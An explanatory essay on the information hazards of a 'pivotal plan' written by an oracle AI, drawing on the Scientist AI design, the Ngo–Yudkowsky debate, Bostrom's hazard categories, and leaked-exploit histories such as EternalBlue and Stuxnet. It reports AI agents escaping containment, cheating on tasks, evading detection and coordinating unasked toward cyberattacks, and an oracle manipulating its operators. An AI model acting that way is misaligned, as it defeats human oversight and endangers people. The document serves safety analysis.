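# Information hazards in the content of an oracle's pivotal plan

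## What is an oracle's pivotal plan, and why would anyone ask for one?

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A pivotal act is an act powerful enough to stop others from building AI that would destroy the world. A pivotal plan is an oracle's written answer on how people could carry out a pivotal act, including any designs, code or instructions they would need. There is no known pivotal plan, and no public sign of an oracle that could write one. The idea attracts people who worry about advanced AI because it seems to let them stop less careful developers with the help of a very capable AI that takes no actions itself.

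### Oracles and the Scientist AI

An oracle is attractive because its builders can confine it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines it as a design in which an AI can only answer questions. The paper then notes that answers also change the world. An oracle with goals of its own might trick, bribe or blackmail its readers into giving it more control.

Two proposed designs are meant to limit the danger of an oracle choosing its answers to influence readers. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on rare random occasions when nobody sees the answer and an automatic process scores it against what later happens, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of answers that its builders already believe to be harmless. Neither suits a pivotal plan very well. A plan is long and novel, so nobody could list the harmless ones in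 advance. The counterfactual oracle gives useful answers only where the automatic process can check them. Checking an answer about whether a medical treatment works requires somebody to test the treatment on the occasions when the answer stays hidden, and checking a pivotal plan would similarly require somebody to carry it out.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer design, the Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals and to explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part, the world model, generates theories to explain the data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions, and both track uncertainty explicitly. The three main proposed uses are speeding up human science, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. Stopping other people's projects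 is not among them, though someone else might use the system for that.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current design, which runs in three stages.

1. Ingest. Software turns raw sources into labelled statements. Most text becomes a record that somebody said something ("author A wrote X", with source and date). Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts. Whether X is true stays open, as something for the system to estimate. The hope is that the system learns to explain why people talk as they do, lies and ambitions included, without learning to talk that way itself.
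2. Predict. The core of the system, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number, Q(y | x). This approximates the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y in that context after starting from the same prior assumptions and seeing the same data.
3. Deploy. A layer of ordinary code decides what leaves the system. It can release the answer, withhold it, or first check it against a guardrail, which blocks answers whose release looks too harmful.

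Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after somebody uses its predictions, which is supposed to keep it free of goals. In this design, "honest" therefore means only that the outputs are calibrated and do not depend on what effect they will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power.

The Predictor only returns probabilities, so to get a plan from it, somebody would have to wrap it in code that proposes candidate designs or steps and queries the Predictor for the probability that each will work. Bengio and colleagues assign any creative or goal-directed work to explicit, auditable code of this kind, which they call scaffolding. But their safety argument covers only the Predictor, not agents built on top of it. An oracle that writes pivotal plans would be a Predictor plus a good deal of scaffolding, so assuming that the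 whole system answers honestly goes beyond anything they argue for.

It is also an assumption about a machine that is still being built. Bengio launched the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and work was continuing in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The design paper gives only requirements for the ingest stage, not a finished algorithm.

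### One safe oracle does not stop anyone else

If the oracle works, its owners have a safe and very knowledgeable system, but every other laboratory carries on as before. Having the oracle does not prevent a competitor from building a dangerous agent.

The Scientist AI's designers have a partial answer. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bengio suggested using such systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. But a monitor protects people only where a developer chooses to install it, and Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that some operators may deploy self-preserving AI on purpose, for profit, out of malice, or because they want machines to replace humanity. The agents that would need monitoring already exist. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying,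 cheating and coordinating?* described incidents from the preceding months in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

So a safe oracle leaves the original problem mostly where it was, unless its owners can use it to change what everyone else does. This is the step that leads to pivotal acts, and the place to see it argued is a long text-chat debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a longtime writer on AI risk who thinks that making advanced AI safe is extremely difficult. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful. (Yudkowsky asked readers not to boil the exchange down to his "main" idea, so what follows is a scenario he sketched in one conversation.)

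The scenario starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes possible and developers can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, which assumes that many other social difficulties have been resolved, only a few actors have AGI for between 3 months and 2 years. During that time, they can choose not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many others have the code, and someone scales it that far. If humanity is to survive, one of the early actors has to use the time to do something that keeps the world safe afterwards. That act has to depend on the AI, because anything people could do unaided they could do today, and Yudkowsky knew of nothing they could do today that would work.

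The figures of 3 months and 2 years are Yudkowsky's judgement; he gave no calculation for them. Ngo said he was quite uncertain about how the geopolitics would work, and about how much time would pass between AGI near human level and AGI that threatens human existence. He also objected that the whole framing "builds in doom by default". He expected people to take AGI much more seriously by the time it was close, and he proposed a gentler candidate for the pivotal act, having AI make progress on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean letting the AI write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered more dangerous than having it engineer tiny machines. They did not settle the matter. If Ngo was right, nobody needs a pivotal plan, but someone who agreed with Yudkowsky might still ask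 for one.

### How strong the act would have to be

The best-known example of a pivotal act, "melt all GPUs", is also the most often misunderstood. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it in the same exchange. The plan is to build microscopic self-replicating machines and release them into the open air to melt every graphics processing unit in the world, the type of chip on which developers train and run most AI. Yudkowsky said explicitly that this was not his actual proposal. Machines in the open world would face so many complications that the task would be needlessly hard to get right, and he had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align. He used the example because it is about as powerful as a real pivotal act would need to be, and about as far outside what politicians would currently consider. It also let him tell anyone who was outraged that he did not plan to do it.

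A plan to destroy most of the world's AI hardware at once is still a useful measure of power. Whatever an oracle's owners asked for, the answer would have to be about as powerful.

Ngo then asked about the case that matters for oracles, a system that never carries out its plans and only writes them down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety. If the system is designing microscopic machines, he said, it makes little difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory directly or a human reads them and retypes them into an email. Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested that some listeners would protest that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the planner was only one line of code away from the frightening version that executes its plans.

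Yudkowsky also offered an example of a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The plan is high-level but useless, because nobody needed a computer to come up with it. His point was that the danger from an AI comes from how hard it has to work to find the plan. Something similar holds for the written plan. A pivotal plan is worth asking for only if it contains something that people did not know and could not readily have worked out. Once the oracle has written that down, the hard part is done for its owners, and possibly for anyone else who gets a copy.

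### Three forms a plan could take

Since nobody has a pivotal plan, its contents are guesswork, but the guesses fall into recognisable types.

The plan could be the design of a new technology, such as the GPU-melting machines. The answer would look like a very thorough engineering file, with blueprints, materials and manufacturing steps, and the oracle's owners would then have to build it.

The plan could be an exploit, code or a method that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit. It might identify flaws in the computer systems that rival AI projects run on and explain how to use them to halt or spoil those projects' work. An exploit would take much less building than a new technology, and a larger share of the plan's value would be in the text itself.

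The plan could also be a political or technical scheme that works by consent, in which case its owners might be able to publish it. Ngo suggested two such acts. One was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. The other was to produce strong enough evidence of the danger that world leaders would hold back progress. Yudkowsky thought neither would be enough.

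A real answer could well mix these, for instance a treaty backed by an exploit in case somebody cheats.

### Harm from true information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excludes harm from false information. His examples range from detailed data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, to the bare idea that a fission bomb might be possible. This concern differs from the usual worry about answers from a powerful AI, which is that they will be false or conceal a trap.

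A pivotal plan from an honest oracle closely fits the definition of an information hazard, because a thief could rely on the plan as much as its owners could. If the oracle were deceptive and the plan did not work, the thief would have stolen something useless (or a trap, which would be a different problem).

A pivotal plan is meant to harm the projects it would shut down. Bostrom, however, does not count the chance of rightful harm as a risk. His example is information that helps the police arrest a criminal, though he grants that the criminal would see it differently. On that reading, an owner who justifiably uses the plan against dangerous AI projects creates no information hazard by doing so, although the people running those projects would presumably dispute that the use was justified. The hazard is any other harm the same information makes possible.

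People who discuss oracles tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

- Is the plan secretly faulty? An oracle might insert a flaw or a manipulation that serves some purpose of its own. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo wondered whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that a designer of microscopic machines that spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.
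- Do the owners carry it out well? A sound plan can still fail because the people following it misread a step, run out of money or lose their nerve.
- What happens if other people get the plan, or if somebody turns it to other ends? Here the oracle may have been perfectly honest and the owners perfectly competent.

The 2026 Scientist AI argument addresses the possibility of a secret fault. Bengio and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any single level of fit to the training objective, among all the Predictors that training could start from. C_bad is the factor by which training might raise that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the product to be small, because a harmful deception takes many coordinated errors and nothing in the training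 rewards those errors in particular. Whether that holds in a working system is not yet known. Even an arbitrarily small bound would not help against theft, and the argument does not cover people deliberately using an honest Predictor to cause harm.

The subject here is the remaining case, in which the plan is sound and its owners intend to follow it faithfully, but the danger is that it leaks or that someone uses it for another purpose. There is no pivotal plan to study, so nearly all the evidence comes from analogies with stolen exploits, weapon designs, hazardous biology and recent discoveries made with AI. None of these closely resembles a document that could halt every AI project on Earth.

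## Why is the plan dangerous even if the oracle is honest and its owners are careful?

A pivotal plan has to contain a capability, a way of doing something that nobody could do before. It also contains a choice of target, such as the computers on which rival projects train AI, and restraints on use, such as what to leave alone and when to stop. A thief can keep the capability, change the target and drop the restraints. Retargeting here means turning the capability against something other than its intended target.

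The argument that this makes the plan dangerous goes as follows.

1. To stop every rival, the plan must give its owners a power that the rivals lack and cannot readily counter.
2. The oracle writes that power down in enough detail for people to use it.
3. Anyone can copy text, and the copy works as well as the original.
4. The restraints are also only text, so they bind only readers who accept them.
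5. Anyone who gets a copy and has the means to follow it therefore gains the power without the restraints.

If anything, the oracle's honesty makes the plan more dangerous, because the designs in it work for whoever builds them. Careful owners can make theft less likely, but they can't control what a thief does with the plan. This argument could fail if the owners got the oracle to leave out crucial details, or if thieves lacked the means to build the designs.

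### Melting things other than GPUs

The hard part of the plan to melt every GPU with self-replicating machines is building microscopic machines that copy themselves, work outdoors and destroy things. Targeting only GPUs is a restriction on what those machines do. In an essay for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to burn all GPUs is also powerful enough to build nanotechnology. The file that such an AI would write poses a similar problem, because anyone who could follow it could make self-replicating machines and aim them at things other than GPUs.

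Restricting the machine to GPUs also takes work, which is part of why Yudkowsky thought this act needlessly hard to get right. The machine needs a way to distinguish a GPU from a pacemaker and to stop multiplying when no GPUs are left. A thief who does not care what else it destroys could skip much of that work, and would have an easier engineering problem than the owners had.

This advantage shrinks if the thief wants to be selective. Somebody who wanted to wreck one country's power stations while sparing their own would need a new way of recognising targets, which the stolen plan would not contain. So the easiest misuse is the least selective, which presumably few people want, while misuse that might tempt a government takes extra work.

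Yudkowsky also argued that capabilities generally extend beyond the intended task, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. But he was writing about AI systems, and a document can be much narrower than the system that produced it. For example, code that exploits one flaw in one product doesn't work on a product without that flaw. How far a thief could adapt a plan to other targets would probably depend on how general its contents were.

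| Form of plan | Capability | Intended target and restraint | Possible retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Machines that copy themselves and destroy things | GPUs only, then stop | Other equipment, crops, people |
| Exploit | Control over a common type of computer system | Rival AI projects; halt training and touch nothing else | Hospitals, banks, power grids |
| Scheme by consent | A reliable way to find out what people are computing | AI developers, under agreed inspection | Political opponents |

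### What a thief could learn without the whole file

A thief might get much less than the complete plan. Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the kind of information conveyed, and several of his types apply to a pivotal plan.

A data hazard is the risk from detailed specifications. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the GPU plan, the equivalent would be the DNA sequences and manufacturing steps for the machines, the part that owners would most obviously lock up.

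An idea hazard is a risk that comes from spreading a general idea, even without the details. Suppose an employee reveals that the oracle proposed a self-replicating machine and was confident it would work. A well-equipped laboratory that had dismissed the approach might now spend years on it. Bostrom notes that just demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that somebody else will manage it. The owners of a pivotal plan face this risk even if they keep the plan secret, because carrying it out shows that it can be done. If all the world's GPUs melted one afternoon, for example, everyone would know that this was possible.

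People can also do harm by drawing attention to something that is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An adversary has to search a huge number of possible ways to do damage for the effective ones. If the plan relied on an obscure flaw that engineers had described years earlier and then forgotten, the owners would show the adversary where to look by asking journals to withdraw the old articles. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way.

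An enemy hazard arises when an enemy obtains our information and becomes stronger and more of a threat to us. Bostrom describes countries whose military research leaks to their opponents, so that when war comes "we battle our own inventions". He suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics so heavily that its adversaries would benefit more. A plan against GPUs has the same problem, because the country with the most GPUs has the most to lose. A hostile state with few GPUs could use the plan without changing any of it, including the target.

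### When a single discovery is enough

How bad could it be if many people had the plan? Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to pulling balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a history in which a nuclear bomb needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have revealed the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics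 instead, the students it threw out would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Owners of a pivotal plan who wanted outsiders to keep away from some line of research would face the same dilemma.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means of stopping individuals or small groups before they act, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,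 or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story is fiction, so it can only show what a leaked plan might be like. How closely a real plan resembled it would depend on how easy the plan was to use and how much damage one use did. Bostrom points out that a more destructive technology could ruin everyone even if it were harder to use. A plan for tiny machines that required a large, specialised laboratory would be closer to real nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. An exploit that ran on a laptop would be closer to the story's battery-and-glass bomb, if it could do enough damage.

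People who want a pivotal plan usually believe that advanced AI is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They propose to deliberately develop another technology, powerful enough to stop anyone from building that AI. That might be the right thing to do, but they would then have two dangerous technologies to worry about.

### What the Scientist AI's designers concede

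Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI in 2025, do not claim to have dealt with misuse. They say a user could, for example, use the system to design bioweapons, optimise explosive devices or write propaganda to sway elections. They also explain how someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back the results. One of their example questions is how to build a dangerous new weapon.

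Their technical remedy is the guardrail, but they stress that technical measures alone cannot remove these risks and that laws, regulation and treaties are also needed.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the 2026 safety case, repeats that its argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse.

Whether the guardrail would block a pivotal plan is unclear. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, it compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and blocks the answer if the difference (on a logarithmic scale) is above a threshold. With most requests for a weapon, silence is clearly safer. But the owners of a pivotal plan believe that without it somebody will build AI that destroys the world. If the Predictor also gave that outcome a high probability, and "harm" included it, the predicted odds of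 harm from silence would be high too, and the guardrail might let the plan through. Once the plan is released, the guardrail can't control who reads it.

### Plans that nobody executes

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, circulated a summary of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and the three of them argued over it by email. One point they argued about was whether an AI that only states plans is much safer than one that carries them out.

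Shah was fairly hopeful because a plan does nothing until people execute it. It could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that they did not realise where it was leading. He thought there was a non-trivial chance that safeguards like this would be enough to prevent extinction from AI up to the level needed for a pivotal act.

His summary had also said that Ngo thought narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it, because humans would carry out only the world-saving plans. Ngo rejected this. He thought plenty of humans would be willing to use narrow AI to do things that could destroy the world.

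Yudkowsky replied that leaving the execution to humans is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. If the plans were too weak to do that, the AI would make no strategic difference.

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about misaligned plans, meaning plans that do something their readers did not want. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues for an extreme version of this worry. If we picked a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, executing it would very probably kill everyone. The danger lies in the plan itself, regardless of whether an agent wrote it. An honest oracle that pointed out every side effect would address much of this worry. It would not make theft less dangerous, because the thief's plan would be just as free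 of hidden flaws as the owners'.

Shah's safeguard has the opposite gap. It relies on somebody noticing that the plan leads to disaster and stopping, which could protect well-meaning owners from a bad plan but wouldn't deter a thief who wants the disaster. Ngo's remark is more relevant to theft. Yudkowsky's rock is also relevant, although he was not talking about thieves, because a plan too weak for anyone to misuse badly would probably also be too weak to stop every AI project in the world.

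### Putting the risk into numbers

For the plan to do harm in the wrong hands, other people have to obtain it, be able to carry it out, and choose to. Each step depends on the one before, so the risk is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(others obtain the plan) × P(they can carry it out, given that they have it) × P(they choose to, given that they have it and can)

Suppose the three figures are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1. The risk is their product, 1.5%. If the second figure were 0.8, perhaps because the plan was mostly finished code, the risk would be 6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. But the example shows that a plan that will probably leak could still be a fairly small risk if it is hard to use, and that making a plan easier for its owners to follow also makes it easier for a thief to follow.

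The simple version treats "others" as a single group, but a tiny apocalyptic residual becomes a serious problem once enough people have the means. Suppose a leak, still with probability 0.75, gives the plan to ten separate holders, each with a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of using it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one holder uses it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the overall risk is about 14%. With fifty holders, the overall risk is about 48%.

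Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all the holders need the same rare equipment, then either all of them can carry out the plan or none can, and the risk with fifty holders is only about 15%, because it can never exceed 0.75 × 0.2. Also, one of the last two terms can be high when the other is low, as with the GPU machines, where the easiest misuse is the one that the fewest people would want.

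The chain resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's (2020) framework for deciding whether to publish research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they asked when publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. They were writing about AI research, so the comparison is an analogy in which a leak is something like an involuntary publication.

Their "absorption and application capacity" is close to the second term. It includes whether attackers can understand the material, whether the material is enough by itself or requires much more investment and knowledge, and how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into offensive knowledge or the reverse. Retargeting depends on much the same factors.

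They also consider counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway. The chain leaves this out, so it overstates the harm a leak adds. If another laboratory's oracle would have produced the same plan a month later, the leak mostly changes when attackers get it.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone includes more capable actors when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and less capable ones when the knowledge takes very little skill to apply, as with some ready-made exploit code. A pivotal plan might widen the zone in both directions. Perhaps no human could have found the capability, so even the most advanced state would learn something, and if the plan were an exploit, a fairly unskilled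 thief might be able to run it.

Their main analysis takes attackers as given, so it has no equivalent of the third term. But an appendix extends the framework to people who cause harm without meaning to, such as a graduate student who releases a supposedly harmless computer worm that turns out to be much more virulent than he expected. The third term should include people like him, such as a thief who wants to use self-replicating machines for something modest but gets the stopping mechanism wrong and causes a catastrophe by accident.

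Even with a reliable figure for the chain, the decision to ask for the plan also depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is without a pivotal act. Someone who puts that chance at 50% and expects the plan to work might readily accept a 6% risk of misuse, but someone who puts it at 2% should not.

### Could defenders gain as much as thieves?

The chain also leaves out defenders, which is the weakest point of the argument. If the plan leaked, the people it threatened could read it too and might be able to protect themselves.

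Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a software flaw often improves security, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Physical technology is harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it does not help anyone protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

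*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines whether public advice can favour defenders. It models a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a more capable AI that gives advice both can read. In nearly all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with little more than a system of linear equations, although finding it from scratch is much harder. The paper uses this to prove that if public advice always gives the defender enough to find her best strategy, it always gives the attacker enough to find his, provided he can compute at least as much as she can and can solve such equations.

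A simpler example in the same paper shows the value of secrecy. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. With no information, each gets 1/2 on average. If only one player knows where the treasure is, that player gets 3/4 on average. If both know, each gets 1/2 again. Similarly, the owners of a pivotal plan would lose their advantage if the plan leaked.

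A leak does not always help attackers as much as defenders. Mattsson and colleagues also show that in some games, the AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows. If a thief copied the whole plan, the owners could no longer limit what attackers learn, but they might still release selected parts to help people defend themselves. The zero-sum assumption also matters. Players who both learn where the treasure is end up no worse off than they started, but two countries that both acquire self-replicating weapons could easily be worse off than if neither had them. Deterrence might hold the countries back, as it may have with nuclear weapons, but it would not stop people who do not mind dying.

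Pivotal plans in particular may also be hard to defend against. The intended targets are well-funded AI developers and perhaps governments, who would protect themselves if they could. If a plan still works after they have read it, they must have no affordable defence against it, and other people's defences against a thief who used it would probably fail too. The alternative is a plan that depends on surprise, such as exploiting an unnoticed flaw. Defenders would gain far more from a leak of such a plan, because they could then fix the flaw. But the fix would also ruin the plan for its owners, and a thief could use the exploit too until everyone had installed the fix.

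## What happened when powerful exploits and weapon designs escaped their makers?

In spring 2017, people had nearly two months to install a fix before the first mass attack with a leaked exploit from an American intelligence agency. Microsoft issued the fix for the flaw in Windows on 14 March. On 12 May, malicious software called WannaCry began spreading through the many computers that still had the flaw.

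A few cases are documented well enough to show what happens when a powerful capability escapes its makers. They are only analogies for pivotal plans, and most involve software, which is far easier to copy and use than a weapon design.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, built EternalBlue to break into Windows computers over a network. The exploit relied on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it. iVerify (2026), a phone security company, recounts that the NSA kept the flaw secret from Microsoft and used it in its own operations. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had done this for more than five years, and that they had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

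A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale in August 2016. The public still doesn't know who they were or how they got the tools. In March 2017, apparently after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online for free.

WannaCry followed 28 days later. It locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other computers without anyone clicking on anything. Europol, the European police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries within days. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts, the National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run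 from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, whose hackers seem to have collected less than $200,000 in ransom. The damage could have been much worse, but a British researcher halted most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the software checked before it ran. He hadn't known that this would stop it.

The second attack, NotPetya, began on 27 June. The same two governments blamed the Russian military, which had hidden the software in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back even if they paid. It quickly spread abroad through companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, the American drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, and a White House estimate put the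 total at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was only partly responsible for the damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach other computers, including ones that had the fix.

According to iVerify, criminals also used EternalBlue later that year to spread Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts. The US agency that made EternalBlue wanted quiet access to chosen foreign computers, but other people used the exploit for extortion, sabotage and theft. Some of the worst losses were in the United States and its closest ally, Britain.

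### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers released it by using it, so others could get copies without stealing them. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel built it to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing, although neither government has officially confirmed this. The self-copying program got into the equipment controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz and made them run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

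The computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the program had to copy itself widely to have a chance of reaching them. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. By the end of September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60% of them in Iran. The oldest version Symantec later identified was circulating by November 2007, so the makers were able to use the program for at least two and a half years before anyone noticed it.

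Stuxnet left almost all the machines it infected unharmed because it did damage only where it found the specific arrangement of equipment used at Natanz. The American oil company Chevron, for example, found Stuxnet on its network and reported no damage. A machine for melting only GPUs would need the same kind of selectivity, which seems to have worked very well in Stuxnet's case.

But the restraint covered only the destructive part of Stuxnet. To get into computers, it used four zero-days in Windows, which antivirus companies had to describe publicly so that people could defend themselves. Within weeks, criminals had added one of the four to ordinary malicious software. Microsoft fixed that flaw in August 2010 and again in 2015, because the first fix was incomplete. Between November 2013 and June 2014, the Russian security company Kaspersky detected attempts to exploit it 50 million times,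 on 19 million computers. In 2016, nearly a quarter of the Kaspersky users who encountered any exploit encountered one for this flaw.

Those figures are counts of detections, many of which probably came from old infections that nobody had cleaned up, and there is no good estimate of the money lost. Stuxnet also isn't solely to blame, since Symantec found that some criminals were using the same flaw in 2008, well before anyone had heard of Stuxnet.

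There is no public record of anyone using the centrifuge-wrecking code against another kind of plant. It was so specific to Natanz that anyone adapting it would have had to redo most of the difficult engineering. Its value to others was as proof that software can break heavy machinery.

### The insider at Trenchant

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits and sells them only to the United States and its close allies. It keeps its most sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. These restrictions did not prevent a theft by an executive who had permission to use the network.

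*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, published in journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day, has the fullest timeline. Peter Williams had worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA before he joined Trenchant. In April 2022 he set up an email account as "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The first contract was for about $240,000. Over the next three years he copied at least eight tools from Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, moved them to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent them to the broker. Operation Zero promised him more than $4 million in total.

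Trenchant found out about the leak only in October 2024, thirty months after the first approach. Williams became general manager that same month, and the company had him oversee the employee who was investigating the leak. Someone else lost his job over the leak. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025, a few days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts, he agreed to sell another tool for $500,000. When agents later confronted him with evidence, he confessed.

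Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports the February 2026 sentence and puts the company's loss at $35 million. But Zero Day traces that figure to Williams's own guess at what two of the eight tools were worth, and reports that the court eventually set restitution at $11.3 million. Both figures measure the company's lost sales and give little indication of the harm to anyone whose phone or computer the tools broke into.

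There is almost no public information on that question. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the US Treasury said that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, but the Treasury did not name the user. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. In arguing over his sentence, prosecutors said the exploits could have given a buyer access to millions of devices, while his lawyer said he had picked the ones "least likely to create harm". Neither side publicly identified a victim.

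A stolen exploit is not always as good as the original, because exploits can need maintenance. They can stop working when the maker of the software they attack changes something, so under the contracts the buyer held back part of each price until the code had kept working for a while. In one case, the buyer agreed to pay Williams $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. A thief with no contact inside the company would have had to maintain the exploit alone or see it stop working.

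### Coruna

Coruna is a set of exploits for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that at least three very different groups used it in 2025. In February, Google's researchers captured parts of it from a customer of a company that sells surveillance tools. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack selected iPhone owners in one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the complete set on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any location.

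The researchers do not know how it passed from one group to the next. They suspect an active second-hand market in zero-day exploits.

Who made Coruna is much less certain than who used it. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) quotes iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole, who called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". His evidence includes the code's quality and its comments, which were written by native English speakers. In CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*, he adds that some of the comments read like the inside jokes of American programmers. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code and concluded that Coruna is an updated version of software from a 2023 espionage campaign, which the Russian government had blamed on the United States. That connects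 the two sets of tools but does not identify the author. Both news reports mention Williams, though neither says that he sold Coruna.

The criminals replaced the spies' software with their own, which searched phones for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. iVerify told CyberScoop in March 2026 that the campaign had affected at least 42,000 devices.

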